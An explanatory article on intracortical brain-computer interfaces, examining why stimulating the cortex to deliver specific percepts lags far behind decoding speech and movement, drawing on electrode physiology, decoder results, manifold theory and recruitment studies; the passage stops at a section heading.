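# Why delivering specific content into cortex is harder than reading it out

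## What does it mean to read from the cortex or write to it?

A brain–computer interface links a nervous system to a machine. Most interfaces implanted in people connect to the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which takes part in perception, movement, language and thought. Reading from the cortex, or decoding, means using recorded neural activity to estimate what a person perceives, intends or tries to say. Writing to it means stimulating neurons so that a person or animal receives specific content, such as a light at a certain place or a touch on a certain finger.

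Reading from the cortex has mostly served people with paralysis. Electrodes pick up activity in the part of the cortex that controls movement, and software turns it into cursor movements, commands for a robot arm or, more recently, sentences. Writing to the cortex is meant to give blind people some form of sight and people with spinal cord injuries some feeling in a hand. A few technologists want to do both in healthy people too, to merge human brains with AI systems.

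### Neurons and the cortical sheet

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, typically have a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a thin fibre called the axon that sends them. The signal on the axon is a spike (or action potential), a voltage pulse of about a millisecond that arises when voltage-sensitive channels in the cell's membrane open. An external electric current can open the same channels, which is why stimulation works, as Fernandez (2018) explains in *Development of visual Neuroprostheses*.

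An axon meets another neuron at a synapse. When a spike arrives there, the axon releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire if the sending neuron is excitatory, and less likely if it is inhibitory. Most excitatory neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, many of which send axons to distant areas. Most inhibitory neurons are interneurons, whose axons stay close by.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, published by Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues in 2024, made it much clearer how densely all this is packed. Surgeons had removed a piece of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a lesion beneath it. The team cut about one cubic millimetre of it into some 5,000 slices, imaged each with an electron microscope and reassembled the cells by computer. Google Research, in *Ten years of neuroscience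 at Google yields maps of human brain*, compares the sample to half a grain of rice. It held about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, or more than 9,000 per neuron. Some 65% of the neurons were spiny and presumably excitatory, and 29% were interneurons. Cell bodies filled only about 9% of the volume, while thin axons without an insulating sheath filled about 40%. An electrode tip in the cortex therefore sits mostly among wiring, much of which belongs to cells whose bodies lie elsewhere.

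The figure of 16,000 is on the low side. *Of mice and men*, which compares human and mouse neurons, gives about 25,700 per cubic millimetre for human temporal cortex and about 137,600 for the same region in the mouse. Many stimulation experiments use mice, where a current that spreads through the same volume of tissue will reach at least five times as many neurons as in humans. Interneurons also make up a larger share of the neurons in the human tissue (30%) than in the mouse (12%). The whole human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, though counts vary widely between studies and individuals.

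The sheet has six layers. In the woman's sample they spanned about 3 millimetres, from the surface down to the white matter, where the long-distance fibres run. Signals from the senses arrive mainly in the middle layers, and the deep layers send much of the output to the rest of the brain. Vertically stacked neurons often respond to similar things, and neuroscientists call such a group a column. In primary visual cortex, the cells of one column tend to respond best to edges of the same tilt. Neuroscientists use the word for groups of several sizes, and the borders between columns are seldom sharp.

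Regions of cortex also differ in how directly they connect to the outside world. Primary sensory areas are the first cortical stops for signals from the eyes, skin or ears, and primary motor cortex sends commands down towards the muscles. These areas are laid out as maps, so neighbouring points in primary visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field, and the cortex for touch has a similar, distorted map of the body. Researchers can use these maps when they stimulate cortex. Winawer and Parvizi (2016) recorded from sites in human visual cortex to find each site's receptive field, the patch of the visual field to which it responds. When they then stimulated the same sites, the sensations of light appeared where the receptive fields were.

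Association cortex combines information from several senses and supports memory, language and planning. It takes up much of the human cortex, and nobody has found a map of it that would let a surgeon point to a spot and name the corresponding thought.

### Electrodes and pulses

Surface electrodes are metal discs that rest on the cortex without entering it. They are usually millimetres wide, partly because a smaller disc carrying the same current would begin to split the water around it (*Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies*). In human primary visual cortex, they need 1 to 5 milliamperes to produce a phosphene, a spot or shape of light that a person sees without any light entering the eye (figures collected in the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*). *Toward Long-Term Communication With the Brain in the Blind by Intracortical Stimulation* estimates that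 current on that scale affects a large piece of brain, about a cubic centimetre.

Penetrating electrodes go into the tissue and need far less current than surface electrodes. Delivering small current pulses, in microamperes, through electrodes inside the cortex is called intracortical microstimulation, or ICMS. The best-known penetrating device is the Utah array, a silicon chip of 4 by 4 millimetres with 100 needles set 0.4 millimetres apart, 96 of them usable. In the monkey experiments of *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex*, the needles were 1.5 millimetres long, which should have put their tips between the lower part of layer 3 and the top of layer 5. A team in Spain implanted a Utah array in the visual cortex of a blind woman for six months. Producing a phosphene through one electrode took about 67 microamperes on average, less than a tenth of what surface electrodes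 require, as Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues note in *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses*, a commentary on the trial.

The needles can record as well as stimulate. In a typical session, about a third of the woman's 96 electrodes picked up activity from neurons. But an array touches the cortex at very few points. Each needle's share of cortex is a block 0.4 millimetres on a side and 3 millimetres deep, with a volume of just under half a cubic millimetre. That block holds nearly 8,000 neurons at the density of the temporal sample, and more than 12,000 at the higher estimate.

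The stimulus itself is a train of short pulses. Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of microstimulation frequency in human somatosensory cortex*, give the exact recipe for two men with spinal cord injuries who have arrays in the cortex for touch. Each pulse has two phases:

- a negative (cathodal) phase of 200 microseconds, which does most of the work of exciting neurons
- a pause of 100 microseconds
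- a positive (anodal) phase at half the current for 400 microseconds, which takes the charge back out

Charge is current multiplied by time. At 60 microamperes, the negative phase delivers 12 nanocoulombs, and the positive phase, at 30 microamperes for twice as long, removes the same amount. Engineers call such a pulse charge-balanced. Charge left on the metal would drive chemical reactions that can harm the electrode and the tissue.

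An experimenter can vary the amplitude (2 to 100 microamperes in this system), the width of the phases, the frequency (20 to 300 pulses per second) and the length of the train, and can choose which electrodes to use and in what order. A common test stimulus in people is 60 microamperes at 100 pulses per second for one second, which *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* also reports using for monthly surveys of each electrode. These settings control the current delivered at each site, but the tissue determines which neurons fire.

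### A ladder of content

A percept is a sensation that a person reports or an animal detects, and content is what a percept or thought is about. Contents differ greatly in how much they specify, so it helps to sort them into rungs, from least to most specific.

1. **A detectable event.** The person notices that something happened. Hughes and colleagues tested for this by marking out two one-second windows, stimulating in one of them and asking the participant which it was. Guessing gives 50% correct.
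2. **A location or an intensity.** The light is at the lower left, or the pressure is on the index finger and stronger than before. One of the Pittsburgh participants outlined on a drawing of a hand where he felt each stimulus, and he rated its strength. More current meant a stronger sensation on every electrode tested for it.
3. **A feature.** The person perceives an edge with a certain tilt, or something moving in a certain direction.
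4. **An object.** The person perceives a face, a cup or a spoken word as such.
5. **A proposition or piece of knowledge.** The person comes to know that the bridge is closed, or how a proof goes, without having read or heard it.

Some results fall between rungs. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, the blind woman with the Utah array saw phosphenes from 88 of her 96 electrodes and learned to recognise letters such as I, L, C, V and O. The electrodes supplied several points of light at once. She already knew what an L looks like and recognised it in the points, much as a reader does with the dots of an electronic sign. This is more than a single location, but still far from activating whatever pattern in her brain stands for the letter. Beauchamp and colleagues add that many combinations of electrodes gave her unpredictable shapes or no coherent percept.

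Codes raise a similar problem. A telegraph operator learns to hear sentences in clicks, so in principle a person could learn to understand sentences from taps that they feel on the hand but that are produced by stimulating the cortex. The stimulation would deliver events and their timing, and the person would rely on training to interpret them as sentences. This may be a good way to convey information, but it would have to work better than a screen or an earphone, which already do the same thing without surgery.

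Writing to the cortex is also different from changing a person's state. Stimulation can lift mood, raise alertness, or speed up or disrupt a task without conveying specific content. Winawer and Parvizi note that it can both elicit specific experiences and interfere with them. The practical test for writing is whether the experimenter can pick one of several messages beforehand and the recipient can tell which one it was. A current that makes someone calmer or better at remembering word lists fails that test, even if it is useful as a treatment.

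### From surgical mapping to the 1968 implant

Electrical stimulation of the human cortex dates back to an 1874 report by the American physician Robert Bartholow. Neurosurgeons later used it to identify areas they should not cut. Because the brain itself feels no pain, a patient can stay awake during an operation and describe what a current does at each spot. In 1929 the German neurosurgeon Otfrid Foerster stimulated the visual areas at the back of the brain, and his patients described stars, clouds and pinwheels. Wilder Penfield and his co-workers in Montreal mapped much of the rest of the cortex in people with epilepsy.

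If a current in visual cortex makes a person see light, a set of electrodes might produce a picture, even for someone whose eyes no longer work. *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind* (Ptito, Bleau and colleagues, 2021) reports that John Button built a device on this idea and tried it on a blind patient, who saw flashes and could locate a light source. The implant usually counted as the first came some years later and is described in *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex* (Brindley and Lewin, 1968). Brindley and Lewin placed 80 electrodes against the rear of a blind 52-year-old woman's right hemisphere and connected each to its own small radio receiver outside the skull, so that no wire had to pass through the skin.

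Most electrodes gave her one very small spot of white light, always at the same position in the left half of her visual field. Others gave two or more spots, or a little cloud. With weak currents, the positions roughly matched the maps that neurologists had drawn from soldiers' head wounds. She could easily distinguish phosphenes produced by electrodes 2.4 millimetres apart, and stimulating several electrodes together made her see simple, predictable patterns. The spots moved when she moved her eyes, and after strong stimulation they sometimes lasted for up to two minutes. Brindley and Lewin concluded that an improved version would very probably make a useful prosthesis. The prototype did not let her read, although Ptito and colleagues say that had been the hope.

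The 1968 implant could already convey location and the beginnings of shape. Progress since then has been real but mostly limited to location. *Electrical Stimulation of Visual Cortex* (2017), a review, reported that researchers could predict where a phosphene from a single electrode would appear and how large it would be. Takashi Kozai, who runs a neural interface laboratory, argues in *We Learned to Read. We Never Learned to Write* (2026) that six decades of work have produced little more than the woman's spot of light, although one person now has 400 electrodes. His claim that nobody can choose what such a patient sees goes a bit too far, since the position of a single spot can be predicted well, but it is fair for anything richer than spots and simple outlines.

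Reading from the cortex started later than writing to it but has progressed much further. People who cannot move or speak can now produce sentences through electrodes that record from the cortex, while very similar electrodes used to stimulate it give a blind person a few points of light. If both work with the cortex and use largely the same hardware, why has writing progressed so much less?

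## Why is decoding activity easier than composing it?

Decoding is easier partly because researchers have put less effort into writing. Kozai cites Anna Wang Roe, who also works on stimulation, for the view that the field concentrated on reading and gave writing little attention. But work on writing began decades before work on reading, so neglect cannot be the only reason. In *Writing Complex Information into the Brain*, Jo (2026) attributes the difficulty to hardware, software and basic neuroscience. Jo builds optical interfaces that control thousands of neurons in mice, but still considers writing complex information to be in its early days.

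The tasks themselves also differ, in four ways:

1. A decoder needs only a sample. Many neurons carry overlapping information, so a few hundred can stand in for millions. A stimulator has to produce a pattern that other brain areas respond to as they would to natural activity.
2. Engineers can train a decoder on known targets, such as sentences that a participant repeats from a screen. Nobody has a list of the activity patterns that would make a person hear those sentences.
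3. A decoder's mistakes are visible. A language model can repair many of them, and the user can fix others. Stimulation results in a private experience, which other people know only through what the person says or does.
4. Recording leaves the brain's own activity as it was. Stimulation adds spikes to a circuit that is already busy.

### What decoders can do

The best results come from one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in his speech motor cortex, which controls the lips, tongue and larynx. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of the 39 speech sounds (phonemes) of American English he is attempting. Language models then pick the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term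 independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with about six words per minute when he had used a head-controlled mouse.

When the participant repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. It did less well in conversation, where he rated 53.3% of his sentences as entirely correct, fixed another 12.9% himself and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong.

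Other groups decode different signals. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes two participants who type by attempting finger movements. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) decoded inner speech, meaning words that people imagine without trying to say them.

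| Task | Source | People | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying sentences aloud | Card and colleagues | 1 | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% of words |
| Copying sentences silently, with mouth movements | Card and colleagues | 1 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% of words |
| Conversation at home | Card and colleagues | 1 | 125,000 | 56 | 47% of sentences not fully right at first |
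| Typing with attempted finger movements | Mass General Brigham | 2 | – | up to 22 | 1.6% of words, for the faster typist |
| Imagining short sentences | Kunz and colleagues | 3 | 50 | – | 14–33% of words |
| Imagining sentences from a large vocabulary | Kunz and colleagues | 2 | 125,000 | – | 26–54% of words |

Decoding does not require electrodes that penetrate the cortex. A 2025 system with a dense grid of surface electrodes produced speech about a second after the participant began silently trying to speak. It reached 47.5 words per minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary and 90.9 with 50 set phrases, according to the review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

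Some newer systems skip text and synthesise a voice directly, which preserves tone and timing. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports on one from the University of California, Davis, with a 10-millisecond delay. Listeners could make out 94% of the words, though that figure comes from a reanalysis of recorded data, and outside experts want to see it repeated in real time. A second participant, a trained singer, produced a musical scale. NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) describes an implant that controls an avatar's speech and gestures. Paradromics (2026), a company whose device sits entirely under the skin, says its first participant has used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

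Nearly all of these results rest on one to three people.

### Why a small sample is enough

The 256 electrodes of the man with ALS sit among some two million neurons, at 8,000 or more per electrode, and record only a tiny share of them. A simple model shows why so small a sample can be enough. Suppose each neuron's firing rate equals a signal *s* plus random noise with standard deviation σ, independent across neurons. Averaging *M* neurons leaves *s* unchanged and reduces the noise to σ/√*M*. With 100 neurons, the error is a tenth of that from a single neuron. If half of those neurons fell silent, the error would grow by only about 40%.

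Real neurons share some of their noise, because they share inputs. If every pair has a noise correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × [1 + (*M* − 1)ρ] / *M*

With ρ = 0.1 and *M* = 100, averaging cuts the error threefold, to 0.33σ, instead of tenfold. Even 10,000 neurons would only reduce it to 0.316σ.

But a decoder can do better than a plain average. If two neurons have the same noise, but one fires more when the signal rises and the other fires less, subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and doubles the signal. So correlated noise hurts mainly when it changes the neurons' activity in the same way the signal does. In either case, if the decoder can reach a useful accuracy at all, it can do so with a few hundred channels, without the other two million neurons.

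### Known targets and visible mistakes

A decoder learns its weights from examples in which the correct answer is already known. These are easy to collect, because the researcher can show a sentence on a screen, ask the participant to try to say it, and store the neural activity with that sentence as its label. The system in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier account of the man with ALS, needed only 30 minutes of such training to reach 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day, with another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90.2% with 125,000 words. In the later home system, sentences he confirmed as correct also became training data, and the software kept retuning itself in the background as his neural signals drifted.

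Language models contribute a good deal to decoding accuracy. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, trained a decoder without an external language model on recordings from a participant with ALS. It got 23.8% of characters wrong, most often by misplacing the gaps between words. Card's decoder got 0.8% of words wrong, but the two decoders differ in other ways too, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the language model contributed. Still, text with nearly a quarter of its characters wrong is hard to read, and a language model can correct many of the errors.

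The user can also catch the decoder's errors. The man with ALS knows what he meant to say and sees what the decoder produced. A wrong word doesn't change what he meant, so he can try again. With stimulation, the experimenter knows the intended content, but only the recipient knows the percept. To compare them, the recipient has to describe the percept, and an unfamiliar flicker or tingle is hard to put into words. An animal can only report it by pressing a lever or looking somewhere.

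### A hundred electrodes and 100,000 neurons

Let *r* be a list of the changes in firing rate that stimulation causes in *N* neurons, and *u* a list of the currents on *E* electrodes. If neurons respond roughly in proportion to the current, then

*r* = *Bu*

where *B* is a matrix with *N* rows and *E* columns that gives the effect of each electrode on each neuron. Whatever currents the experimenter chooses, *r* is a mixture of the *E* columns of *B*. The reachable patterns therefore span at most *E* dimensions, or independent directions of change. With 100 electrodes and 100,000 neurons, that leaves at least 99,900 dimensions out of reach. For a target pattern picked at random, even the best currents would produce only about √(100/100,000), or 3%, of its length. The remaining error would be almost as large as the target.

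Even though neurons do not respond in strict proportion to current, setting the currents on 100 electrodes can produce only a 100-dimensional family of activity patterns, curved instead of flat. Sending several pulses in succession can reach more dimensions. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes a population by its state *x*, the circuit dynamics *A* that carry this state forward and the inputs *u* from outside. In a linear model like this, the effect of one pulse has already spread through the circuit when the next arrives, so ten successive pulses on 100 electrodes could reach up to 1,000 dimensions. To use them, the experimenter would have to know *A* well, and the activity would pass through unintended patterns before reaching the intended one.

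Reading activity, like writing it, is limited by having far fewer electrodes than neurons. A hundred electrodes yield a hundred numbers at a time, too few to reconstruct the activity of 100,000 neurons. Decoders work because they only need to recover something much simpler than that activity, such as a phoneme or a cursor direction.

Perhaps writing activity into cortex, too, requires controlling only a few dimensions. Suppose the areas downstream respond only to *k* combinations of the neurons' firing rates, *z* = *Cr*, where *C* is a matrix with *k* rows. The experimenter then has to get *z* right and can ignore the rest of *r*. If *E* is at least *k* and the *k* rows of *CB* are independent, the equation *CBu* = *z* has a solution for every *z*. With *k* = 10, a hundred electrodes would be more than enough, and errors in the other 99,990 dimensions would not matter. The number of neurons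 alone therefore doesn't show that writing is harder than reading.

How well a linear scheme like the one above works depends partly on how large *k* is. An article in The Transmitter uses the example of a bowl. Two coordinates are enough to specify a point on the bowl's surface, but the surface takes up three dimensions. Neural activity can curve in the same way, so activity described by a few underlying variables may occupy many more dimensions, and a linear scheme has to cover all of them.

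Firing rates also cannot fall below zero. Suppose a downstream area responds to the firing rate of one neuron minus that of a second, and each fires 5 spikes per second at rest. A single electrode drives the second neuron twice as strongly as the first. *E* and *k* both equal 1, so there are enough electrodes. But more current makes the difference more negative, and to make it positive the current would have to suppress both neurons. When the second falls silent, the first still fires at 2.5 spikes per second, so the difference cannot exceed 2.5. A target of 10 is therefore unreachable, even though the equation has a solution. More electrodes with different effects would loosen this limit, but each has a limited range of safe currents.

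The largest obstacle is that nobody knows *C*. The experimenter needs only the product *CB*, which has 1,000 entries for *k* = 10 and *E* = 100, and could try to measure it by stimulating each electrode and observing *z*. But *z* is inside the brain, and a participant's reports reveal little about it. Saying which of two time windows contained a stimulus provides at most one bit of information, whereas half an hour of prompted speech gives a decoder hundreds of labelled words. Recording from the downstream areas would help if experimenters knew which areas to record from and what their activity meant. Different areas may also respond to different combinations of the same neurons, and an area's response may change with attention or the task. According to Kozai, experimenters can choose the pattern without knowing what sensation it will produce.

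### Pushing activity off its usual paths

Neurons in a circuit constrain one another, so they normally produce only a small subset of the conceivable joint activity patterns, called the neural manifold. If two neurons always rise and fall together, their manifold is a diagonal line on a plot of one neuron's activity against the other's, and an electrode that drives only one of them pushes the pair off that line. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, compare the brain to a clock. To learn how a clock works, one should turn whole cogwheels, keeping their atoms in place relative to one another. Random stimulation is like moving the atoms one by one. The more neurons there are, the smaller the part of a random perturbation that lies along a low-dimensional manifold.

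Jazayeri and Afraz count phosphenes as off-manifold because people describe them as unlike ordinary vision. Strong stimulation of visual cortex still makes animals turn their eyes towards the apparent light, so some of the signal reaches downstream areas. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no new experiment, and an odd percept is indirect evidence about a pattern of firing. O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, tested this more directly in monkeys.

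Researchers used a virus to make excitatory neurons in the motor cortex of two macaques sensitive to light. While the monkeys reached for targets in four directions, the researchers lit the cortex for 200 milliseconds at set moments on randomly chosen trials. Neurons up to 2 millimetres away responded strongly. The light shifted the population's activity by more than the largest distance between any two states it passed through during normal reaches. Yet the monkeys' hands followed their usual paths, and the activity returned to normal soon after the light went off. The only change in behaviour was a modest delay in starting the reach when the light hit premotor cortex at the go signal.

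Much of the light's push on activity lay in the dimensions where activity varies most during a reach, so the light had not simply pushed activity in directions unrelated to reaching. To explain this, the team built a network model of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units, in which a subspace with one dimension for every 100 units governed the movement. Extra input to the excitatory units also drove the inhibitory ones, and the two effects soon cancelled. Only the part of the input inside the governing subspace had lasting effects. For a random input, that part has √(*K*/*N*) of the input's length, where *K* is the number of dimensions in the subspace and *N* the number of units, or 10% in this model. The researchers had fitted the model only to trials without stimulation, and it still reproduced the responses to light.

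When researchers record from a population, they see the dimensions in which activity varies most, and these are a natural target for stimulation. But strongly perturbing activity along them had almost no effect in these monkeys. A good decoder of reaching could still have used those dimensions, so even excellent decoding may not reveal *C*.

Electrical stimulation in two other macaques did bend some reaches in mid-movement, mostly when the electrode was in primary motor cortex, but deflecting a reach is much easier than producing a chosen one. The more the stimulation distorted task-related activity, the more the movement changed. An earlier conference abstract, *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states* (O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues, 2022), described the effect on neural activity as a contraction, which suggests that the current reduced the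 differences between neural states instead of setting up a new one. The optogenetic and electrical experiments used different animals and recording methods, so they are not a clean comparison of the two techniques.

The order in which activity unfolds may matter as much as its pattern at a given moment. Activity normally moves along the manifold in particular directions, and the commentary *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* proposes to distinguish disturbances that follow those directions ("on-dynamics") from those that don't ("off-dynamics"). Artificially induced spikes would usually be off-dynamics, even when the pattern at a given moment looks natural.

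Researchers also use the terms "inside-manifold" and "outside-manifold" for a different kind of experiment, by Sadtler and colleagues, which *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* analyses. The experimenters changed the decoder's rule for turning neural activity into cursor movements, without sending current into the brain. Monkeys learned the new rule much more easily if their existing activity patterns were enough to follow it. This is evidence about which patterns a brain can readily produce by itself, but little evidence about which patterns an electrode can impose.

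Crude stimulation can succeed where anatomy already groups similar neurons. If the neurons in a column all respond to the same feature, driving them together produces activity close to a natural pattern. Long-distance connections can also help by distinguishing neurons according to where they project. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment in which rats judged sounds, and stimulating auditory cortex indiscriminately made them perform worse. When the experimenters activated only the neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, the rats' decisions shifted in the direction predicted by those neurons' preferred frequencies. This put a small amount of specific content into a decision, through a pathway whose role the experimenters already had good reason to suspect.

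### Does the comparison flatter reading?

Speech decoders read attempted movements of the mouth, and nobody has shown that they can read arbitrary thoughts. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a registry of 920 reports and datasets, points out that a system that displays text may have chosen it from a list of candidates, transcribed exact words or reconstructed a rough meaning.

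The inner-speech study is the best test of how much can be read out of cortex. Kunz and colleagues found that imagined words produced patterns in motor cortex similar to those of attempted words, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. Some uninstructed inner speech was decodable too. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count progressed. But when participants thought about a favourite film quotation or something from their own lives, most of the output was gibberish.

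So the objection is largely right, and it narrows the claim. Reading works best close to the brain's output, where a few dozen phonemes or a few directions of movement summarise what the neurons are doing. It is fairer to compare this with writing close to the brain's input, in primary sensory cortex, but the difference there is still large. The equivalent of a speech decoder would be a stimulator that made someone hear several chosen phonemes per second, whereas the best stimulators produce spots of light and the feeling of touch on a finger. For abstract thought in association cortex, the comparison can't be made, because no device reads it well.

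Cochlear implants are a harder case because they write very well. They stimulate the auditory nerve of people with severe hearing loss, and after some practice many users can follow speech in quiet without lip-reading, even on the telephone. A typical implant has 12 to 22 electrodes for a nerve with some 30,000 fibres. It works despite this mismatch because *k* is small and *C* is largely known. Position along the cochlea corresponds to pitch, so a processor can divide sound into frequency bands and send the loudness of each band to the matching electrode. People with normal hearing can understand speech in quiet with only about four such bands. The rest of the auditory system handles the implant's signal much as usual, and the listener fills gaps from context, as a language model does for a decoder.

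This shows that writing to a nervous system is not inherently difficult. But stimulating the periphery does not guarantee a natural percept. Jazayeri and Afraz cite an experiment in which researchers stimulated the retina with spots of light about as wide as a single cone, the type of cell that detects colour. People reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before.

Results also tend to get worse when implants stimulate further along the pathway from the ear to the cortex. Auditory brainstem implants, which stimulate the next stage after the auditory nerve, usually give much poorer speech understanding than cochlear implants, although many recipients had tumours there that may have damaged the area. The maps in sensory cortex help in the same way as the cochlea's map of pitch, but only for a few simple quantities such as position.

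## Which neurons does a pulse activate, and for how long?

In the equation *r* = *Bu*, each column of *B* lists how strongly one electrode drives every neuron. For most of the history of brain stimulation, nobody could measure such a column, because a stimulating pulse masks neurons' much smaller voltages. Since 2009, researchers have used microscopes to watch neurons respond in living tissue. A stimulus's recruitment is the set of neurons it causes to fire, directly or through synapses. In the cortex, these neurons are scattered, and the set keeps changing while the stimulation lasts.

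### From current to spikes

A cathodal (negative) pulse through an electrode in the cortex acts in five steps:

1. **The voltage around the tip changes.** In uniform tissue, a current *I* through a small tip changes the voltage at distance *r* by ρ*I*/(4π*r*), where ρ is the tissue's electrical resistivity. With ρ at about 3 ohm-metres, a typical value for cortex, 10 microamperes change the voltage by 24 millivolts at 0.1 millimetres from the tip and by 2.4 millivolts at 1 millimetre.
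2. **Nearby membrane depolarises.** The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. A cathodal pulse makes the outside more negative too, so the difference shrinks. If it shrinks enough, sodium channels open and a spike starts. In a long axon, what counts is how unevenly the outside voltage changes along the fibre, because an even change would shift the inside by the same amount.
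3. **Axons fire before cell bodies.** Axons have lower thresholds, partly because they carry many sodium channels near their start and at the gaps in their insulating sheath. In 1998, Nowak and Bullier concluded that stimulation in the cortex's grey matter activates axons and not cell bodies. They drew on a difference in timing: very short pulses are enough to excite an axon, whereas a cell body needs much longer ones.
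4. **The spike runs both ways.** A natural spike starts near the cell body and travels outwards. A spike that starts partway along an axon travels outwards to the synapses (orthodromically) and also back to the cell body (antidromically).
5. **Synapses spread the effect.** Each spike that reaches a synapse excites or inhibits further neurons. In a fast train, the effects of successive pulses add up, so neurons can fire that a single pulse would have left silent. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* gives an example of how far this reaches: a single pulse in the ventral premotor cortex can excite neurons in the primary motor cortex.

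A neuron may fire because the electrode tip happens to be next to its axon, even if its cell body is far away and its usual inputs are inactive.

### The growing ball

In 1968, Stoney, Thompson and Asanuma measured how much current it took to fire single neurons in the motor cortex of cats from different distances. The threshold rose roughly with the square of the distance:

*I* = *I*₀ + *Kr*²

*I* is the threshold current for a neuron at distance *r*, *I*₀ is the threshold when the tip is right beside the neuron, and *K* describes how steeply the threshold rises with distance. A pulse can activate neurons with a smaller *K* from farther away.

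*Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an early estimate that a 40-microampere pulse directly excites cell bodies up to 400 micrometres away. If we leave out *I*₀, the radius is √(*I*/*K*), and this estimate gives a *K* of 40/0.4², or 250 microamperes per square millimetre. But *K* varies widely between neurons, and researchers also often use an average of about 1,300 for the large cells that send axons to the spinal cord. The table shows the radius for both values of *K*, and the number of neurons a sphere of that radius would contain at the density of the human temporal sample (16,000 per cubic millimetre).

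| Current | Radius, *K* = 250 | Neurons in the ball | Radius, *K* = 1,300 | Neurons in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µA | 0.20 mm | 540 | 0.09 mm | 45 |
| 50 µA | 0.45 mm | 6,000 | 0.20 mm | 500 |
| 60 µA | 0.49 mm | 7,900 | 0.21 mm | 660 |

A current five times as large reaches 2.2 times as far and activates 11 times as many neurons. With the lower *K*, the 60 microamperes common in human tests would reach past the neighbouring needles of a Utah array, which are 0.4 millimetres away.

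For decades, most people thought that a weak pulse activates the few neurons nearest the electrode tip and a stronger pulse activates a larger ball of neurons around it.

### Scattered cells instead of a ball

Harvard Gazette's *Neural response to electrical currents isn’t localized, as previously believed* (2009) describes how Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid at Harvard Medical School tested this picture in mice. They put into the cortex a chemical that brightens when a neuron's calcium level rises, which happens whenever the neuron fires. Then they stimulated the tissue and watched it through a two-photon microscope, which can show single cells below the surface of a living brain. Because they measured light rather than voltage, the pulse did not drown out the response.

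Even at the lowest currents, some of the neurons that responded were very far from the tip, while many close to it did not respond. As the current increased, the gaps filled in. The researchers then moved the tip by 10 micrometres, less than the width of a neuron. About the same number of neurons responded as before, but they were entirely different ones.

The team concluded from this that the current had excited only the axons in a tiny sphere around the tip, and that spikes had run along these axons to cell bodies scattered through the tissue. If the current had instead activated a ball of cell bodies, nearly all the same neurons should have responded, because two balls with a radius of 0.2 millimetres whose centres are 10 micrometres apart share 96% of their volume. Histed compares the cortex to a box of unwound yo-yos, where a pencil pushed into the box touches a few strings whose discs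 can be anywhere.

The current-distance law can still hold for each axon, but with a much larger *K*. If 10 microamperes excite axons only within 20 micrometres of the tip, *K* is 25,000, a hundred times the value that gives the 0.2-millimetre ball. This difference is plausible because thin axons without a sheath are much harder to excite than the thick, insulated axons of the cells Stoney's group studied.

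The calcium imaging signal is too slow to show exactly when a neuron fired, and it may miss single spikes. The microscope also images only a thin slice of cortex at a time.

Kumaravelu, Sombeck and colleagues (2022), in *Stoney vs Histed*, used a computer model to ask whether both findings could be right. The model is a column of cortex whose neurons have realistic shapes and synapses. It has 6,410 neurons, according to *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination*, a 2026 study that uses the same model. Kumaravelu's team stimulated the column with single pulses of different strengths and recorded where each spike started and which cell bodies it reached.

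Every spike the current triggered directly began in an axon, not in a cell body or dendrite. As the current rose, the volume in which spikes started grew, as Stoney's group had proposed. But the axons in that volume belonged to neurons spread over a larger territory, which stayed about the same size. A stronger current fired a larger share of the neurons in that territory, as Histed's group had seen.

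This reconciliation comes from a simulation of one column and a single pulse, so it cannot show what happens beyond the column's edges or during a long train of pulses. An earlier simulation, *Computational modeling of direct neuronal recruitment during intracortical microstimulation in somatosensory cortex* (2013), found neurons firing up to several millimetres from the electrode and suggested that this spread may be why the sensations are so often unnatural and inconsistent.

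### Does distance still matter?

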